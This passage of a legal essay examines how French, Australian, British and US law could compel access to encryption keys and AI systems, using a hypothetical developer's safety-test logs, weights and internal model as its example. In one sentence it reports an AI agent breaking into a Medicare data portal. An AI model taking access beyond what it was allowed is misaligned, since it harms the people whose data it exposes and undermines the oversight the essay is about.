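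That comparison fails if Larkfield can change the model's instructions, its filters or the version behind the account once it knows what the inspector wants to ask. It also fails if the regulator needs more from the staff than a login. An engineer who has to devise tests, choose the settings and explain the results contributes knowledge and judgement, much as Saunders did when he answered the inspectors. A careful regulator would write its own questions and have employees only run them. If it did need an explanation from an employee, the statute should stop prosecutors from using that explanation against the employee.

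### The investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors have already tried to compel access to a company's algorithm, though not under Article 434-15-2. In January 2025, a member of parliament and a senior official reported suspicions that someone was using the algorithm of the social media platform X for foreign interference. The Paris prosecutor's office handed the case to the gendarmerie, a national police force, that July (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The suspected offences were tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one.

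On 19 July 2025 the office sent X a judicial request for its recommendation algorithm. According to ThePrint's *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*, it offered a secure channel that would have given investigators confidential access. X announced that it had refused access to the algorithm and to real-time data, "as we have a legal right to do". FBC News' *Paris prosecutors* (2025) reported that prosecutors replied that they had asked for information about the algorithm, not private data.

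Prosecutors probably relied on Article 77-1-1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which gives them a general power to demand information during a preliminary inquiry. The basic penalty for ignoring such a demand is a fine of €3,750, although ThePrint also mentions possible obstruction of justice charges. The decryption offence would not have helped, because X was withholding the algorithm itself, not a key to it.

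Investigators searched X's French offices on 3 February 2026. By then the case also covered Grok, the AI chatbot on X, after complaints that it had led to the spread of Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. The Parquet de Paris (2026) summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and called employees as witnesses. The law firm DDG says the search was an attempt to seize technical information on the ranking algorithms, material about Grok and internal documents. X called it "law enforcement theater", according to DW. Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) reported that Musk did not attend his interview. Yaccarino did not attend hers either.

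In May the Parquet de Paris (2026) opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge, and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three X and xAI companies under formal investigation. If those summoned do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) describes a book in which Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling in late August for Musk to face formal investigation.

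Neither of the prosecutor's 2026 statements mentions X handing over the algorithm or what the search found, and neither lists refusing a key among the suspected offences. Investigators may also have had trouble getting help abroad. *US rejects French requests in Musk's X investigation*, from the news aggregator ThreatCluster, reports that the US Justice Department turned down French requests for assistance, though this is weak evidence. Investigators could have similar trouble with a developer that keeps its records and models outside France. If Larkfield had a Paris office, searching it would achieve little unless someone there could log in to the servers that held the logs and weights.

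## Australian orders to unlock data and to build a means of access

In Australia, section 3LA of the *Crimes Act 1914* (2025) lets a magistrate order people to help police reach data stored on a computer or accessible from it. The order can therefore cover a company's data on remote servers when police search its office and find only laptops. Such an order depends on somebody already being able to reach the data. The Assistance and Access Act 2018 goes further by sometimes letting the government make a company build a means of access that it lacks. Both kinds of order matter for AI, since a developer may have the key to its own test logs but no safe way to let an outsider inspect its models.

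### Helping police to open a computer

Only police can apply for a section 3LA order, and they need a search warrant first. The computer or storage device may be at the place they are searching, on a person they search under the warrant, or among the things they have seized or taken away to examine. The magistrate must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the device holds evidence or gives access to it.

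The magistrate must also be satisfied that the person named in the order is a suspect, the device's owner or lessee, an employee or contractor of the owner or lessee, or someone who uses or administers the system or has done so in the past. The person must also know something relevant about the device, its network or the measures that protect its data. Police can apply for an order without telling the person, as they did in 2018 for an order about a Samsung phone. That order later came before the Federal Court of Australia.

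An order can require any information or assistance that is reasonable and necessary for police to access the data, copy it or put it into readable form. A person might have to reveal a password, or log in and export the files. If the device is no longer at the searched premises, the order must specify where and by when the person has to help. An order made before police seize a device lapses when they seize it, but they can apply for another.

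Failing to help is an offence only if the person is "capable of complying", according to the text on AustLII, a free legal database. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term rises to ten years if the warrant concerns a serious offence, which generally means one punishable by two years or more in prison. The British maximum for refusing to hand over a key is normally two years, which was also the Australian maximum until the 2018 Act raised it.

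Suppose federal police suspect Larkfield of a crime over its claim about the safety tests and search its Sydney office. An engineer's laptop there can access the encrypted logs on the cloud servers. A magistrate could order the engineer to decrypt the logs. This would give police what they wanted from demand 3 without the audit key leaving the company.

Demand 5, for the weights, is more likely to succeed here than under the British or French law, because section 3LA extends to copying data that police can reach from the laptop. Police would still need grounds to treat the weights as evidence. Larkfield could reply that the weights, unlike the logs, don't show whether it lied about its tests.

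Section 3LA is less useful for the remaining demands. An account that only lets its holder query a model gives no access to stored data. For the master credential, police would need orders against at least three of the five employees who hold its parts, and some of them may be abroad. A safety regulator that suspected no crime could not use the section.

### Requests and notices under the 2018 Act

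The Assistance and Access Act added a scheme to Australia's telecommunications law under which agencies can seek technical help from companies. The mildest measure is a technical assistance request, which a company may refuse. The heads of Australia's main intelligence agencies, the federal and state police, and certain other crime-fighting agencies can make one. A company that agrees is protected from civil liability for the help it gives.

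A technical assistance notice is compulsory, but it covers only help the company can already give. The head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence agency, or a police chief can issue one, although a state chief needs the federal police commissioner's approval. The company might have to remove encryption it has applied, provide technical information or help an agency use its service.

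A technical capability notice can require the company to develop a new ability to help. The Attorney-General issues it at the request of ASIO or a police chief, and the communications minister must approve it. The company normally gets at least 28 days to comment on the proposed notice, and can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former senior judge. The Attorney-General must take that assessment into account but does not need a serving judge's approval to issue the notice.

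Police can use the compulsory notices only to help enforce the criminal law against serious offences (those with a maximum sentence of at least three years) or to help foreign authorities do the same. ASIO can use them to safeguard national security. Agencies can also make voluntary requests for some wider intelligence purposes. Whoever issues a notice must believe that it is reasonable and proportionate and that compliance is practicable and technically feasible. A notice cannot replace a warrant, so an agency that would ordinarily need a warrant to read someone's messages still needs one.

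The Act bars agencies from asking or requiring a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or other electronic protection, or to leave one unrepaired. A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced only into technology connected with a particular person, such as one suspect's phone, but agencies still cannot seek such a weakness if it would be likely to endanger other people's information. The ban expressly covers building a new ability to decrypt. A separate rule prevents the Attorney-General from using a capability notice to make a company develop a means of removing its own electronic protection.

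The phrase "whole class of technology" is vague. It could mean all encrypted messaging or one company's messaging app, and the ban forbids more if the class is defined narrowly. A company that objects would probably have to argue the point in secret, because disclosing information about a notice without authority can carry five years in prison.

A company that ignores a compulsory notice faces a civil penalty of up to 47,619 penalty units, or about A$15.7 million at the unit value the government set in late 2024. That is many times the French fine for a company that refuses to hand over a key. Companies had little reason to test the penalties early on, because up to June 2019 police made seven voluntary requests and issued no compulsory notices of either kind.

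### Larkfield as a communications provider

The scheme applies to "designated communications providers", which include anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, and many of the companies that develop software for such services. An electronic service is, broadly, one that lets people access material over a telecommunications network. Larkfield would almost certainly qualify, because it sells access to the deployed model in Australia and its customers receive text over the internet.

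The internal model is a harder case because the help that a notice requires must be connected with the activities that bring the company within the scheme. If only Larkfield's staff in other countries use the internal model, the company can argue that the model has nothing to do with the service it sells to Australians. An agency could answer that Larkfield uses the internal model to test or improve the deployed one, if that is true. The agency would have a simpler argument if any staff who used the internal model worked in Australia.

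An Australian assistance notice depends on what the company can already do, whereas a British section 49 notice covers only keys that already exist. Larkfield can create an account in minutes, so demand 1 could succeed without a capability notice. Part of demand 2 could too, if Larkfield already had a way to give a newcomer limited access to the internal model.

An assistance notice could also require Larkfield to decrypt its logs, as in demand 3. The master credential would be much harder to justify, because Larkfield could offer narrower access. An agency might argue that the weights are technical information, but it would have to explain why a copy was proportionate when Larkfield could run the model on the agency's behalf.

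All of this applies only when police or ASIO are asking. A safety regulator cannot issue any of these requests or notices, and checking a developer's safety claim is not a permitted purpose. The regulator could refer the matter to the police if it suspected the claim was a serious fraud, or to ASIO if the model seemed to threaten national security, but the developer's help would then be for that agency's investigation. To inspect models routinely, a regulator would need its own statute.

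### Apple and the British capability notice

Britain also has technical capability notices, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Secretary of State gives them to telecommunications operators, which can include internet companies, so that the operators can help when an agency later obtains a warrant or other authorisation. A notice can require an operator to be able to remove encryption that the operator has applied. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve each notice. Australia does not require such approval, but its law, unlike the British Act, explicitly bans systemic weaknesses.

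Apple's dispute with the British government concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that gives iCloud accounts Apple's strongest encryption. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) explains that the feature creates and stores the keys on users' devices. Apple never has them, so it cannot read the accounts even when it receives a lawful request. A section 49 notice demanding the keys from Apple would therefore fail to obtain them.

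The government gave Apple a capability notice instead, and in February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. The notice's terms are still secret, but Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) cites Apple's support page as showing that people outside Britain could still turn it on in late November 2026.

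Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. According to the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal named Apple and revealed what the case was about. That August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.

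The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because of an unspecified "change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two other claimants filed a separate complaint, which Privacy International describes in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. The tribunal had planned to hear that complaint in December 2026, but the parties agreed that this was no longer practical.

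On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a capability notice. It rejected the government's argument that confirming this would damage national security, finding that Britain's adversaries would learn nothing from the confirmation that they could not learn elsewhere. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful. According to Carmichael and colleagues, the parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

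Until then, the case is better evidence of how companies respond to such notices than of what the law permits. Apple seems to have removed a product feature in one country rather than redesign it, and its British customers lost the protection. In a statement quoted by Martin, the government describes the notice as simply requiring Apple to "maintain the ability" to help investigators. When the feature is off, Apple can read much of what customers store in iCloud, so by this account the government was trying to stop Apple from giving up access it already had.

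An order of that kind lies somewhere between using an existing key and building a new means of access, and it could suit audit records well. A regulator could forbid developers from deleting their safety-test logs or encrypting them so that the company itself could no longer read them. Larkfield could comply cheaply without making any customer less secure. But the British power would not support such a rule, because its notices exist to help with surveillance warrants and similar authorisations, which do not include safety audits.

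Secrecy would also be harder to defend in an audit than in a police investigation. Police may need to hide their methods from suspects, but a regulator checking a public safety claim usually has no suspect to alert, and the public has an interest in knowing how closely the regulator looked. The secrecy Britain imposed on Apple drew a complaint to the tribunal from two members of the US Congress. They said Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

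### An order to build an audit interface

Suppose now that Larkfield's engineers read the test logs and query the internal model with tools that also give access to customers' conversations and the weights. Larkfield has no user account that limits an inspector to the logs and the model. The regulator tells it to build an audit interface that would let inspectors read the logs and query the internal model but not change or copy anything else.

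Section 3LA would not support this order. Police with a warrant for the logs might get an engineer to write a short program to export them, since that is a reasonable way to reach existing data. A permanent interface for future inspections goes well beyond what police need to read those logs.

An assistance notice would work only if Larkfield could produce the interface with what it already had, for example by changing the permissions on an existing tool. Employing programmers who could build almost any interface should not be enough, because the government would then rarely need a capability notice, and companies would lose the consultation and independent assessment that come with one. The sensible reading is that an assistance notice covers setting up an account or running a tool, while substantial new engineering requires a capability notice.

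A capability notice is therefore the closest match, but it would still fail because the law reserves these notices for crime and national security. If Parliament gave a safety regulator a similar power, Larkfield could object that any new way into its systems is a security weakness. But an interface to one company's test logs hardly affects a whole class of technology, and Larkfield could keep it away from customer data. Larkfield's objection would be much stronger if the regulator insisted on an interface that relied on the master credential, or one that the regulator could use from its own offices at any time without Larkfield's knowledge.

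The Australian scheme's rule on costs would be another problem. A company that complies with a notice should normally neither profit nor bear the reasonable costs of complying. This is fair when the state needs help investigating somebody else, but less obviously so when the regulator is checking the company's own product. A new statute could make Larkfield pay for complying.

Larkfield might also do what Apple did and withdraw from the country that made the demand. Australians would lose the deployed model, but the internal model would keep running elsewhere, and the regulator would lose its main leverage over the company. The regulator would also have nothing to inspect, whereas Apple's withdrawal at least left the British government with accounts that Apple could open.

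### Australia's plans after the Medicare breach

Australia may soon write a law for AI developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator and new duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government.

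The industry department's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on a company that did not allow independent checks. This approach would avoid most obstacles in the older laws. The authorities would not need a warrant, a suspected crime or a seized device, and it would not matter whether a model credential counted as a key. Australian companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so Larkfield could not refuse on that ground.

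The government also published 18 recommendations from a review of the breach and has accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several. One is to consider making developers report incidents, including cases of "misaligned behaviour", by a deadline. Another is to explore protections for those who report, similar to existing rules that limit how agencies can use what companies tell them about cyber incidents. Such protections would also help with access, since an engineer who feared prosecution would have less reason to withhold an explanation.

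A third recommendation is to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Such penalties could eventually cover a flat refusal to admit evaluators, but for now they are only an option for officials to study. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 and has not published the review. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people capable of testing these models would come from.

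The announcement also leaves open what it means to "allow" an evaluation. Larkfield might offer the institute an ordinary customer account and explain that it has no interface for outsiders to use the internal model. That might be enough to comply unless the bill covers unreleased models and requires developers to build whatever access an evaluation needs.

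## When US law treats handing over a key as testimony

An Australian magistrate could order a Larkfield engineer to unlock her laptop under threat of prison. In the United States, she could object that the order would make her a witness against herself. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument in *Minteh* by focusing on the data behind the passcode rather than the passcode itself. American courts start with the act the government wants to compel and ask what the person would tell the government by doing it.

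A Fifth Amendment claim has three elements. The government must be compelling the person, for instance with a court order backed by jail for contempt. The compelled statement or act must be testimonial, meaning that it communicates a fact or belief from the person's own mind. It must also be incriminating, but providing a single link in the chain of evidence that prosecutors need is enough. Compulsion and incrimination are often easy to show in passcode cases, so most of the argument is about whether the statement or act is testimonial.

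Evidence from a suspect's body is generally not testimonial, because providing it doesn't make suspects reveal what they know. Police can make suspects give blood or a handwriting sample, stand in a lineup or try on a blouse, even though any of these may help to convict them.

### *Fisher*, *Doe* and *Hubbell*

Handing over papers is harder to classify, because it is a physical act that can also convey information. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the tax authority demanded working papers that taxpayers under investigation had obtained from their accountants and passed to their lawyers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment did not protect the papers' contents, because nobody had forced anyone to write them. But under the act-of-production rule, a taxpayer who produced the papers would implicitly be saying that they existed, that he had them and that he believed they were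 the ones demanded.

The taxpayers still lost. Accountants usually prepare such papers when they work on a client's return, and the government was not relying on the taxpayers' honesty to prove that the papers existed. Their existence and location were a "foregone conclusion", so a taxpayer who admitted having them added "little or nothing to the sum total of the Government's information". The taxpayers also could not vouch for the papers, because somebody else had written them. The Court left open whether the outcome would differ for a taxpayer's own private records.

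The modern test of what is testimonial comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Doe v. United States* (1988). A grand jury wanted the records of accounts it suspected Doe of holding in the Cayman Islands and Bermuda. A judge ordered him to sign a form telling foreign banks to release the records of any account he could withdraw from, and held him in contempt when he refused. The Supreme Court held that a communication is testimonial only if it "explicitly or implicitly" relates a factual assertion or discloses information. Signing the form was not testimonial because the form did not admit that any such account existed, even though the signature would help the government find incriminating evidence.

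Justice Stevens, dissenting, contrasted making a suspect surrender the key to a strongbox with making him reveal the combination to a wall safe. The majority accepted the contrast and thought signing the form was more like surrendering the key. American lawyers have argued ever since about which a passcode resembles. US courts have generally treated it like the combination, according to a primer from NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers. The English judges in *R v S and A* compared a password to the key, even if it exists only in someone's head.

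Comparing passcodes to keys and combinations settles less than it seems to. In *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* (Kerr, 2019), the law professor Orin Kerr points out that a suspect who types in a passcode unseen does not reveal any combination, and that surrendering a physical key can be testimonial too. Someone subpoenaed to find a key and bring it to a grand jury would, by doing so, admit that it existed, that she had it and that it was the right one. The same reasoning would apply to the small hardware devices that some companies issue to staff for logging in.

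The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hubbell* (2000) concerned a much broader demand. A prosecutor who suspected Hubbell of breaking a plea agreement subpoenaed eleven categories of documents. Hubbell claimed his Fifth Amendment privilege, received immunity for the act of producing the documents, and handed over 13,120 pages. The pages contained evidence of unreported income, which the prosecutor had not been investigating, and he charged Hubbell with new offences.

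The government argued that it would never need to tell a jury where the documents had come from. The Court replied that the prosecutor had already used Hubbell's testimony by relying on him to identify and gather the documents. This was like making him answer a long list of questions about what he had and where it was. The immunity covered whatever the prosecutor derived from that testimony, so the charges had to be dismissed. The prosecutor had also conceded that he could not show with "reasonable particularity" that he had known about the documents beforehand. The appeals court had set that standard for documents, and other courts later applied it to passcodes.

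### Telling, typing and producing files

A suspect who says her passcode aloud is making a factual claim. "The passcode is 4071" can be true or false, and it comes from her memory. The Utah Attorney General (2024) has questioned whether this is testimonial when the passcode has no meaning of its own and communicates nothing else. But federal prosecutors conceded, in a case the D.C. Circuit decided in 2025, that compelling a defendant to communicate a password would be testimonial.

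If a person types a passcode without letting anyone see it, the government does not learn the characters, even if they spell out a confession. Kerr thinks she communicates only that she knows the passcode.

An order to produce decrypted files can require much more. She might have encrypted some files separately, or put them in a hidden volume, a part of the disk that investigators cannot detect without her help. To obey, she would have to reveal that those files existed and where they were. Kerr therefore recommends orders that require a suspect only to get past particular password prompts, with investigators doing the searching.

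### Fingerprints

Unlocking a phone with a fingerprint uses a physical trait, but the act may also communicate something. Federal appeals courts have reached different results. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), police grabbed Payne's thumb and pressed it to his phone. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* explains that the Ninth Circuit found this took no mental effort from Payne and was like taking his fingerprints or drawing his blood. Minnesota's highest court had reached a similar conclusion in 2018.

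The D.C. Circuit (2025) ruled the other way in *United States v. Brown*. An FBI agent wanted to unlock the phone of a man named Schwartz, who had been at the Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021. Schwartz offered three passwords, but none worked. The agent then got him to unlock the phone with his thumb, but could not later remember how. The trial judge found that the agent had compelled Schwartz to unlock it, and the government conceded this.

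The D.C. Circuit held that by obeying, Schwartz had communicated that he knew how to open the phone, that he controlled it and that the finger he used was the password. It compared his act to a lie detector test, in which a bodily response reveals a thought. It also reasoned that blood or handwriting incriminates someone only after analysis or comparison, whereas unlocking a phone immediately shows who controls it. This second argument is weaker, because controlling a phone usually incriminates someone only once investigators know what is on it.

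Agents photographed messages on the unlocked phone. Seven months later, they used those messages, and the fact that Schwartz's print opened the phone, to get a second warrant and extract the rest of its contents. The D.C. Circuit held that the trial judge should have excluded all of this evidence, which was nearly everything the government had found.

The D.C. Circuit considered its ruling consistent with *Payne* because the Ninth Circuit had said the result might have been different if police had made Payne choose the finger. On that reading, police may choose a suspect's finger and press it to the phone, but they may not order the suspect to open the phone. This distinction follows from asking what the suspect communicates, but it oddly favours the method that uses more force.

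Ormsbee (2025), in *Opening Pandora's Phone*, points out that, oddly, a passcode as simple as 1-1-1-1 commonly gets more protection than a face or a fingerprint. He wants the Supreme Court to reconsider the privilege along the lines Justice Thomas suggested in *Hubbell*, so that it covers any incriminating evidence a person has to produce, whether or not producing it is testimonial. That would treat all locks alike, but it would also threaten the rule in *Fisher* that lets the government demand existing business papers. Much of regulation depends on that rule.

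### What the government must already know

Even if typing in a passcode is testimonial, the government can compel a suspect to do it under the foregone conclusion rule if the suspect would be telling the government nothing new. Courts disagree about what a suspect tells the government by entering the passcode.

Kerr argues that a suspect who unlocks a device says only that she knows the passcode, because that is all she needs to know to obey the order. He knows the passcode to his sister's phone but not what is on it, so he would say nothing about its files by unlocking it. Investigators may infer that a person who knows a passcode also uses the phone, but that inference is not part of what the person said. The files are not compelled testimony either, because nobody forced their author to create them. It follows that if the government can prove from other evidence that the suspect knows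 the passcode, unlocking the device adds nothing to its case and she has no privilege to refuse.

Such evidence is often available. Police might take a phone from a suspect's pocket, find her fingerprints on it and hear it ring when they dial her number. Kerr's test still protects some people. If three people share a house and police find one encrypted computer there, with no sign of who uses it, all three can refuse to enter the password.

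The highest courts of New Jersey, Illinois and Massachusetts take broadly the same view. In *State v. Andrews* (2020), the Supreme Court of New Jersey reasoned that the passcodes existed, that Andrews had possessed and used the phones, and that a passcode can be shown to be genuine by using it to unlock the phone. It concluded that he was surrendering the passcodes rather than testifying.

Kerr's essay deals only with typing in a passcode unseen, but Andrews had to disclose his passcodes. The difference matters because a suspect who says her passcode tells the government something it did not know. The foregone conclusion is only that she knows the passcode. Kerr sees no obvious counterpart to the foregone conclusion rule when the government compels an answer to a direct question, and "What is your passcode?" is such a question. Law Journal Newsletters (2021) objects that the New Jersey approach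 stretches a narrow exception to cover nearly everyone who owns a mobile phone.

The EFF (2023), a digital rights group, also opposes the rule for typing. Its brief to the Supreme Court in the Illinois case, *Sneed v. Illinois*, argued that entering a passcode is not an act of production, so an exception made for producing documents cannot apply. Kerr reasonably answers that courts should judge an act by what it communicates, since raising a hand in reply to a question can communicate the same thing as saying yes. He adds that without the exception, people could put unprotected records out of reach by making sure that only they could hand them over.

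The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, applied a stricter test in 2012. Investigators suspected a man, also known only as John Doe, of keeping child abuse images on several encrypted hard drives. A subpoena ordered him to produce the decrypted contents. An examiner could tell that Doe had used the encryption program TrueCrypt, but not whether the encrypted parts held any files.

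The court thought that by decrypting the drives, Doe would admit that he knew of potentially incriminating files and where they were, that he controlled the encrypted parts, and that he could decrypt them. The government could treat this as a foregone conclusion only if it already knew, with reasonable particularity, what files were there. It did not, so Doe could refuse. Indiana's highest court also focused on a phone's contents when it upheld the privilege in *Seo v. State* (2020).

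This view relies on *Hubbell*. Unlocking a device is like delivering documents, because the government wants the files and the suspect makes them available. Someone who delivers documents admits that they exist and that she has them, so the government should have to show that it already knew about them. The D.C. Circuit's description of the thumbprint supports this reasoning. The court found that Schwartz had disclosed the "existence, authenticity, and ownership" of the documents on his phone, but it did not apply the foregone conclusion rule.

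Kerr objects that Hubbell had to search for documents, decide which ones matched the subpoena and bring them in, whereas a suspect who types in a passcode only unlocks the device. Investigators then search it under a warrant that must already describe what they are looking for. Since they don't depend on the suspect to choose the files, Kerr sees no reason to make them describe the files to overcome her privilege.

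This argument is persuasive for an order that only requires typing a password. It is less persuasive as a criticism of the Eleventh Circuit's result, because the subpoena ordered Doe to produce decrypted contents, and TrueCrypt can create hidden volumes. Kerr accepts that the result may have been right for that reason, though he thinks it is hard to read the opinion as relying on it.

In *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019), Pennsylvania's highest court refused to apply the foregone conclusion rule to compelled passcodes at all. Utah's highest court also upheld the privilege in *State v. Valdez* (2023). According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog to which Kerr contributes, both rulings conflict with New Jersey's on whether a suspect can be forced to disclose a password.

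The argument for Pennsylvania's position is that a remembered passcode exists only in the suspect's mind, so making her disclose it means making her speak, whereas the taxpayers in *Fisher* only had to hand over papers. The government normally cannot make a suspect speak just because it already knows the answer. For example, it cannot force a murder suspect to confess, however strong its evidence.

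The main drawback of protecting passcodes under the Fifth Amendment is that a suspect can lock away records she would have had to produce if they were in a filing cabinet. For this reason, Kerr thinks courts should resolve doubts in the government's favour. He warns that legislators may otherwise choose harsher measures, such as requiring companies to keep a way to decrypt their customers' data. This is a reasonable policy argument for making a suspect enter her passcode, but not for making her tell it to an officer, since she could enter it herself.

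The courts also haven't settled whether prosecutors may tell a jury that the defendant unlocked the device. Kerr thinks they should not be allowed to, because they overcame her privilege by insisting that they did not need what unlocking it revealed. Such a rule would address much of the concern behind the Eleventh Circuit's test. It would also fill the same gap in French law.

### The split in 2026

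The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to settle the matter, turning down *United States v. Apple MacPro Computer*, a federal decryption case, in 2018 and *Andrews* in 2021. In 2024, Utah asked the Court to review *Valdez*, and *Brief of Indiana and 16 Other States as Amici Curiae* (Rokita and Barta, 2024) supported the request. In 2025, Ormsbee still described the courts as divided, and no later Supreme Court decision appears to have resolved the conflict.

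Most courts now accept that unlocking a device or giving a passcode is testimonial, according to the Federalist Society's *SCOTUS Asked If 5th Amendment Bars Compelling Defendants to Unlock Electronic Devices*. Courts disagree about whether and how the foregone conclusion rule applies. A federal circuit's rulings bind only the federal trial courts in its region, and the rulings of a state's highest court bind only that state's courts. So the answer can depend on where prosecutors bring a case and whether they are federal or state.

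Federal trial judges outside the Eleventh Circuit do not have to follow its rulings. In *United States of America v. Jatiek Smith et al* (2023), the New York judge Jed Rakoff rejected that court's test and adopted Kerr's. Federal agents had stopped Smith at Newark airport and demanded his phone and password. Rakoff held that Smith's knowledge of the password was a foregone conclusion, because he was carrying the phone and had used it in front of the agents before they asked.

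Rakoff treated giving a password and physically unlocking a phone as the same act, with the same implied message. That goes further than Kerr's essay, and he did not explain why the password itself counted as something the government already knew.

### An engineer told to type in a passphrase

Suppose federal prosecutors suspect a Larkfield engineer of deleting failed safety tests before the company announced that the internal model had passed. Agents with a warrant seize her personal laptop from her home and find an encrypted disk. A judge orders her to type in the passphrase without showing it to anyone. It matters that the laptop and its contents are her own, because companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination and their employees generally cannot claim it over company records.

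The order compels her because she could go to jail for contempt if she refused. Typing the passphrase would communicate that she knew it. If the disk held the missing tests, that knowledge would help show she had taken them. She therefore has a privilege to refuse unless the foregone conclusion rule applies.

If the judge followed Rakoff, the prosecutors would only have to show that she knew the passphrase, though courts disagree on how strong their proof must be. A colleague's account of watching her unlock the disk that week might be enough. If three engineers had shared the laptop and nobody knew which of them had encrypted the disk, she could refuse.

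In Florida, the prosecutors would also have to show that they knew, rather than merely suspected, what was on the disk. If Larkfield's servers had recorded her copying forty named test files to that laptop the night before she deleted the originals, that would make a strong case for reasonable particularity, at least for those files. Companies log their staff's activity far more thoroughly than most people log their own phone use, so the Eleventh Circuit's test may be easier to meet in an investigation like this than in an ordinary criminal case.

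State prosecutors in Pennsylvania could not use the foregone conclusion rule to make her say the passphrase. She would have a good argument that typing it deserves the same protection, because both require her to recall it.

The wording of the order could matter as much as the place. An order to "produce all deleted safety tests" would make her decide which files were safety tests, find them and perhaps reveal a hidden volume. She would be doing what Hubbell did, and her claim would be stronger under any of the legal tests. If the laptop had a fingerprint reader, agents in California could probably choose one of her fingers and press it to the sensor. In Washington, D.C., ordering her to unlock the laptop herself would probably be unconstitutional.

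Where the privilege applies, it lets a person refuse to hand over a key, but not destroy the evidence. Federal prosecutors have charged an Atlanta man, Samuel Tunick, with giving border agents a "duress" passcode that wiped his phone, according to SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026). Tunick is fighting the charge and argues that the seizure of his phone was unlawful.

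Prosecutors who cared more about the tests than about the engineer could give her the kind of immunity Hubbell had. She would then have to type in the passphrase, and they could not use the disk, or anything it led them to, against her. If they charged her anyway, they would have to prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. But her immunity would not protect Larkfield, so they could still use the tests against the company.

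A regulator not pursuing a crime might not need to offer immunity. *Hubbell* repeats an older principle that people cannot use the privilege to avoid a regulatory scheme whose purposes are unrelated to enforcing the criminal law. People must file tax returns, keep required records and report accidents even if this produces evidence against them. A general duty to keep safety-test logs and show them to inspectors could fit that principle. An order aimed at one engineer whom prosecutors already suspected would be much harder to defend on that ground.

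## Companies, employees and who may refuse

The engineer in the last example could resist because the laptop and everything on it were her own. The test logs on Larkfield's servers would be different because of the collective entity rule. Under this rule, companies and other organisations have no privilege against self-incrimination, and the people who hold an organisation's records cannot use their own privilege to withhold them. The rule developed in cases about account books and letters, and it is harder to apply to encryption keys.

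### From *Hale v. Henkel* to *Braswell*

In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a company officer who already had personal immunity tried to claim the privilege on the company's behalf. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that a corporation is a "creature of the State" and that the State may inspect the books of corporations it creates. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), a company president refused to hand over copies of the company's letters because they might incriminate him personally. The Court ruled against him because the letters belonged to the company and, by taking charge of them, he had accepted a duty to let the authorities inspect them.

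The reasoning in *Hale* did not fit trade unions, which are created by their members. When the Court extended the rule to unions in 1944, it reasoned instead that officials hold a union's papers as its representatives. *Bellis v. United States* (1974) applied the rule to a partner in a three-person law firm that had already dissolved, so an AI developer would not gain the privilege by organising itself as a partnership. A sole proprietor may still have a privilege against handing over business records, because he represents only himself.

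Randy Braswell had run his business as a sole proprietor for fifteen years before he moved it into two companies. His wife and mother were directors, but he made all the decisions. In 1986 a grand jury ordered him to produce the companies' records. He accepted that the Fifth Amendment protected neither the companies nor the contents of the records, but argued under the act-of-production rule that delivering them would be testifying against himself.

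The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). A company can act only through people, so when a custodian (the person who holds the company's records) hands over records, the law treats the act as the company's. The majority also worried that letting custodians refuse would make white-collar crime harder to prosecute. The company could appoint a substitute to produce the records, but the substitute might not know where to find them.

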